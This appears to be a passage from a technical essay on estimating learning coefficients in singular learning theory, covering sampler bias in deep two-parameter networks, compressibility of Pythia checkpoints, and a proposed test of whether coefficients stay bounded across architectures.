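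Lau and colleagues retuned the sampler for each range of network sizes, reducing the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and raising the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the sampler measures the local one at a randomly chosen solution. Lau and colleagues do not expect the two to differ much in these networks, but are not certain.

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the comparison into a benchmark with known local coefficients and used it to test five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each parameter was the most accurate.

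The estimates are much worse for the two-parameter networks that repeat the same weights in every layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* compares exact and sampled values at the zero function, using the same sampler settings throughout:

| Layers | Exact λ | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
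| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate is too low, and the error grows with depth. The exact coefficient is 31 times as large with one layer as with five, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 113. The sampler can also rank two networks in the wrong order. With two layers, the exact coefficient is 0.188 for a network that cubes each number between layers and 0.150 for one that takes fourth powers, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093.

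The sampler probably did not travel far enough (derived here). Its noise had variance 10⁻⁵ per step, so 10,000 steps move each parameter by about 0.3. With five layers, D grows at most like the 62nd power of the distance from the origin, so it is practically zero that close to the origin. More steps might fix this, but the example shows that the same sampler settings can produce different biases in different architectures.

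### Compressing the Pythia language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* applies the estimator to much larger networks, the Pythia suite of transformers, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. The paper estimates λ at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps, for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It then measures how far each checkpoint can be compressed before its loss rises by 0.5.

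The main method is quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. In each model, the number of values needed rises linearly with λ̂, with R² of at least 0.98 when the fit includes only a selected range of checkpoints. A cruder quantisation, which sets the range of values by the largest weight, gives the same trend but worse linear fits.

The relation to λ̂ is weaker for other methods. Factorisation replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The share of parameters that must be kept mostly rises with λ̂, but this share levels off late in training for the largest model. When the experimenters added noise in proportion to each weight, checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less of it. Noise of the same size for every weight gave no such clear pattern. Removing attention heads at random gave loss curves too irregular to compare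 with λ̂.

The strong correlation for quantisation could arise because both λ̂ and the number of values needed tend to rise during training, rather than because of complexity. The paper notes that their curves look similar when plotted against the training step.

The fits also do not confirm the formula they are based on. To leading order, the paper's theory predicts (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At the tolerance ε = 0.5 this is λ/d, which is at most half a bit because λ ≤ d/2 (derived here). But rounding each weight to one of just three values already takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

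The estimates themselves are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and the paper lists this among the unsolved problems of the method. The pull towards w\* may be partly responsible (derived here). A direction in which the loss has curvature μ should add ½ to λ, but with the pull it adds

½ × tμ/(tμ + γ).

In the largest linear networks, γ was 1 and t was about 72,000, so any direction with curvature well above 0.00001 counts almost fully. In the Pythia runs, γ was 300 and t was 30, so a direction with curvature 10 adds only ¼, and one with curvature 0.1 adds 0.005.

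Even with perfect estimates, a relation within one suite would not be evidence of invariance. Each Pythia fit covers several functions in one architecture, whereas an invariance theorem is about one function in several architectures. Suppose three functions have coefficients of 100, 200 and 300 in one architecture and 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 in another. If compressibility rises in equal steps from each function to the next, both fits are straight lines, yet the difference between a function's two coefficients grows from 900 to 2,700.

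Comparing Pythia models of different sizes does not test for a bound either, because they do not compute the same function. The sampler's step size also varied between them, from 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Because nobody fully understands how such settings affect the estimates, the paper compares λ̂ only between checkpoints of the same model.

### A test across architectures

A direct test would go as follows (the design is derived here):

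1. Choose two architectures and a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … of rising complexity. For each function, construct weights that compute it exactly in both architectures.
2. Use the same inputs, noise variance, n and t for both networks, and generate the labels from f_k without noise.
3. Estimate λ at several different solutions in each architecture and keep the lowest reliable value for each.
4. Repeat with more data, more surplus units and other sampler settings until the estimates settle. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, choose their settings in this way, by looking for a range in which the estimate does not depend on them.
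5. Plot the difference and the ratio of the two values against k.

The first step could use Boolean functions of increasing circuit size. On a finite set of inputs, even tanh and ReLU networks can compute exactly the same functions if they have enough units. But the inputs have to get longer as k increases. With N possible inputs and one output, λ is at most N/2 if the network can vary all N outputs independently near a solution. For ten-bit strings this limit is 512, so the difference in λ between any two such architectures would stay bounded.

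The second step requires noise-free labels because noise can create a false difference. For a regular model with λ = 1,000 and a million noisy data points, the estimator gives about 1,000 at the trained minimum but only about 928 at the true parameter, because the trained parameter fits some of the noise.

Three pairs of linear models with known coefficients show what the possible outcomes look like:

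| Pair of models | λ at k = 10 | λ at k = 100 | λ at k = 1,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k weights; k + 3 weights | 5; 6.5 | 50; 51.5 | 500; 501.5 | Difference stays at 1.5 |
| Cubed weights; plain weights (zero function) | 1.7; 5 | 16.7; 50 | 166.7; 500 | Ratio stays at 3 |
| One shared weight; k separate weights | 0.5; 5 | 0.5; 50 | 0.5; 500 | Ratio grows with k |

The first outcome would support an additive bound, the second only a factor bound, and the third neither. The sampler should reproduce these patterns before anyone relies on it for networks whose coefficients are unknown. An additive bound is the hardest to test because, at k = 1,000, the difference in the first row is only 0.3% of λ, far smaller than the errors in the two-parameter networks.

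### How the test can fail

If the two networks learn their weights from data, they may end up computing different functions, which would show up as different outputs on new inputs. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had a related problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They wanted the learning coefficients of two idealised predictors but could measure only those of trained transformers that approximate them. For one predictor, the estimates unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 training tasks, which they took as a sign that the approximation might be incomplete.

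The estimates may also miss the global minimum of the local coefficient, as a sampler started at −1 would in the earlier example D = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴. If different solutions for the same function give different values, the search has to continue. An apparent gap between architectures could disappear once someone finds a solution with a lower coefficient in the architecture with the higher estimate.

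Surplus units raise λ in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, so padding can produce a gap unrelated to f. The effect appears as a change in the estimate when units are added without changing the function. For tanh networks, subtracting the estimate for the zero function in the same network removes most of this effect.

When n is too small, the estimate keeps changing as the data set grows. For the family y = abx, whose λ is ½, even perfect sampling gives about 0.42 with a million data points and 0.46 with 10¹² (derived here). The logarithm in the volume law causes this error, so the error varies with each architecture's multiplicity. The estimate also depends on the temperature. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, find that with a smaller t the estimate captures only coarser features of the data, so estimates for two networks sampled at different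 values of t are not comparable.

A negative estimate means the sampler has found parameters with lower loss than w\*. This can easily happen with trained networks, and Chen and Murfet think language models are unlikely to be at a local minimum of the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull toward w\*, but warn that these can keep the sampler too close to w\* to measure the geometry. With exact weights and noise-free labels, the squared error at w\* is zero, its minimum, so a negative estimate would point to a mistake in the code.

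### The nearest existing measurements

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to carry out this test. The comparison of two-parameter networks comes closest, because networks of every depth compute the zero function exactly. But a single function cannot show whether the difference stays bounded as functions become more complex.

One could test a fixed-tolerance bound by measuring volume directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume around a trained network at a chosen cutoff, using far fewer samples than SGLD. Its method can replace the loss with the divergence from the trained network's own outputs, so the network does not have to be at a minimum of the loss. The volume around one solution is only part of the total, so the result is an upper bound on S_A(f, ε).
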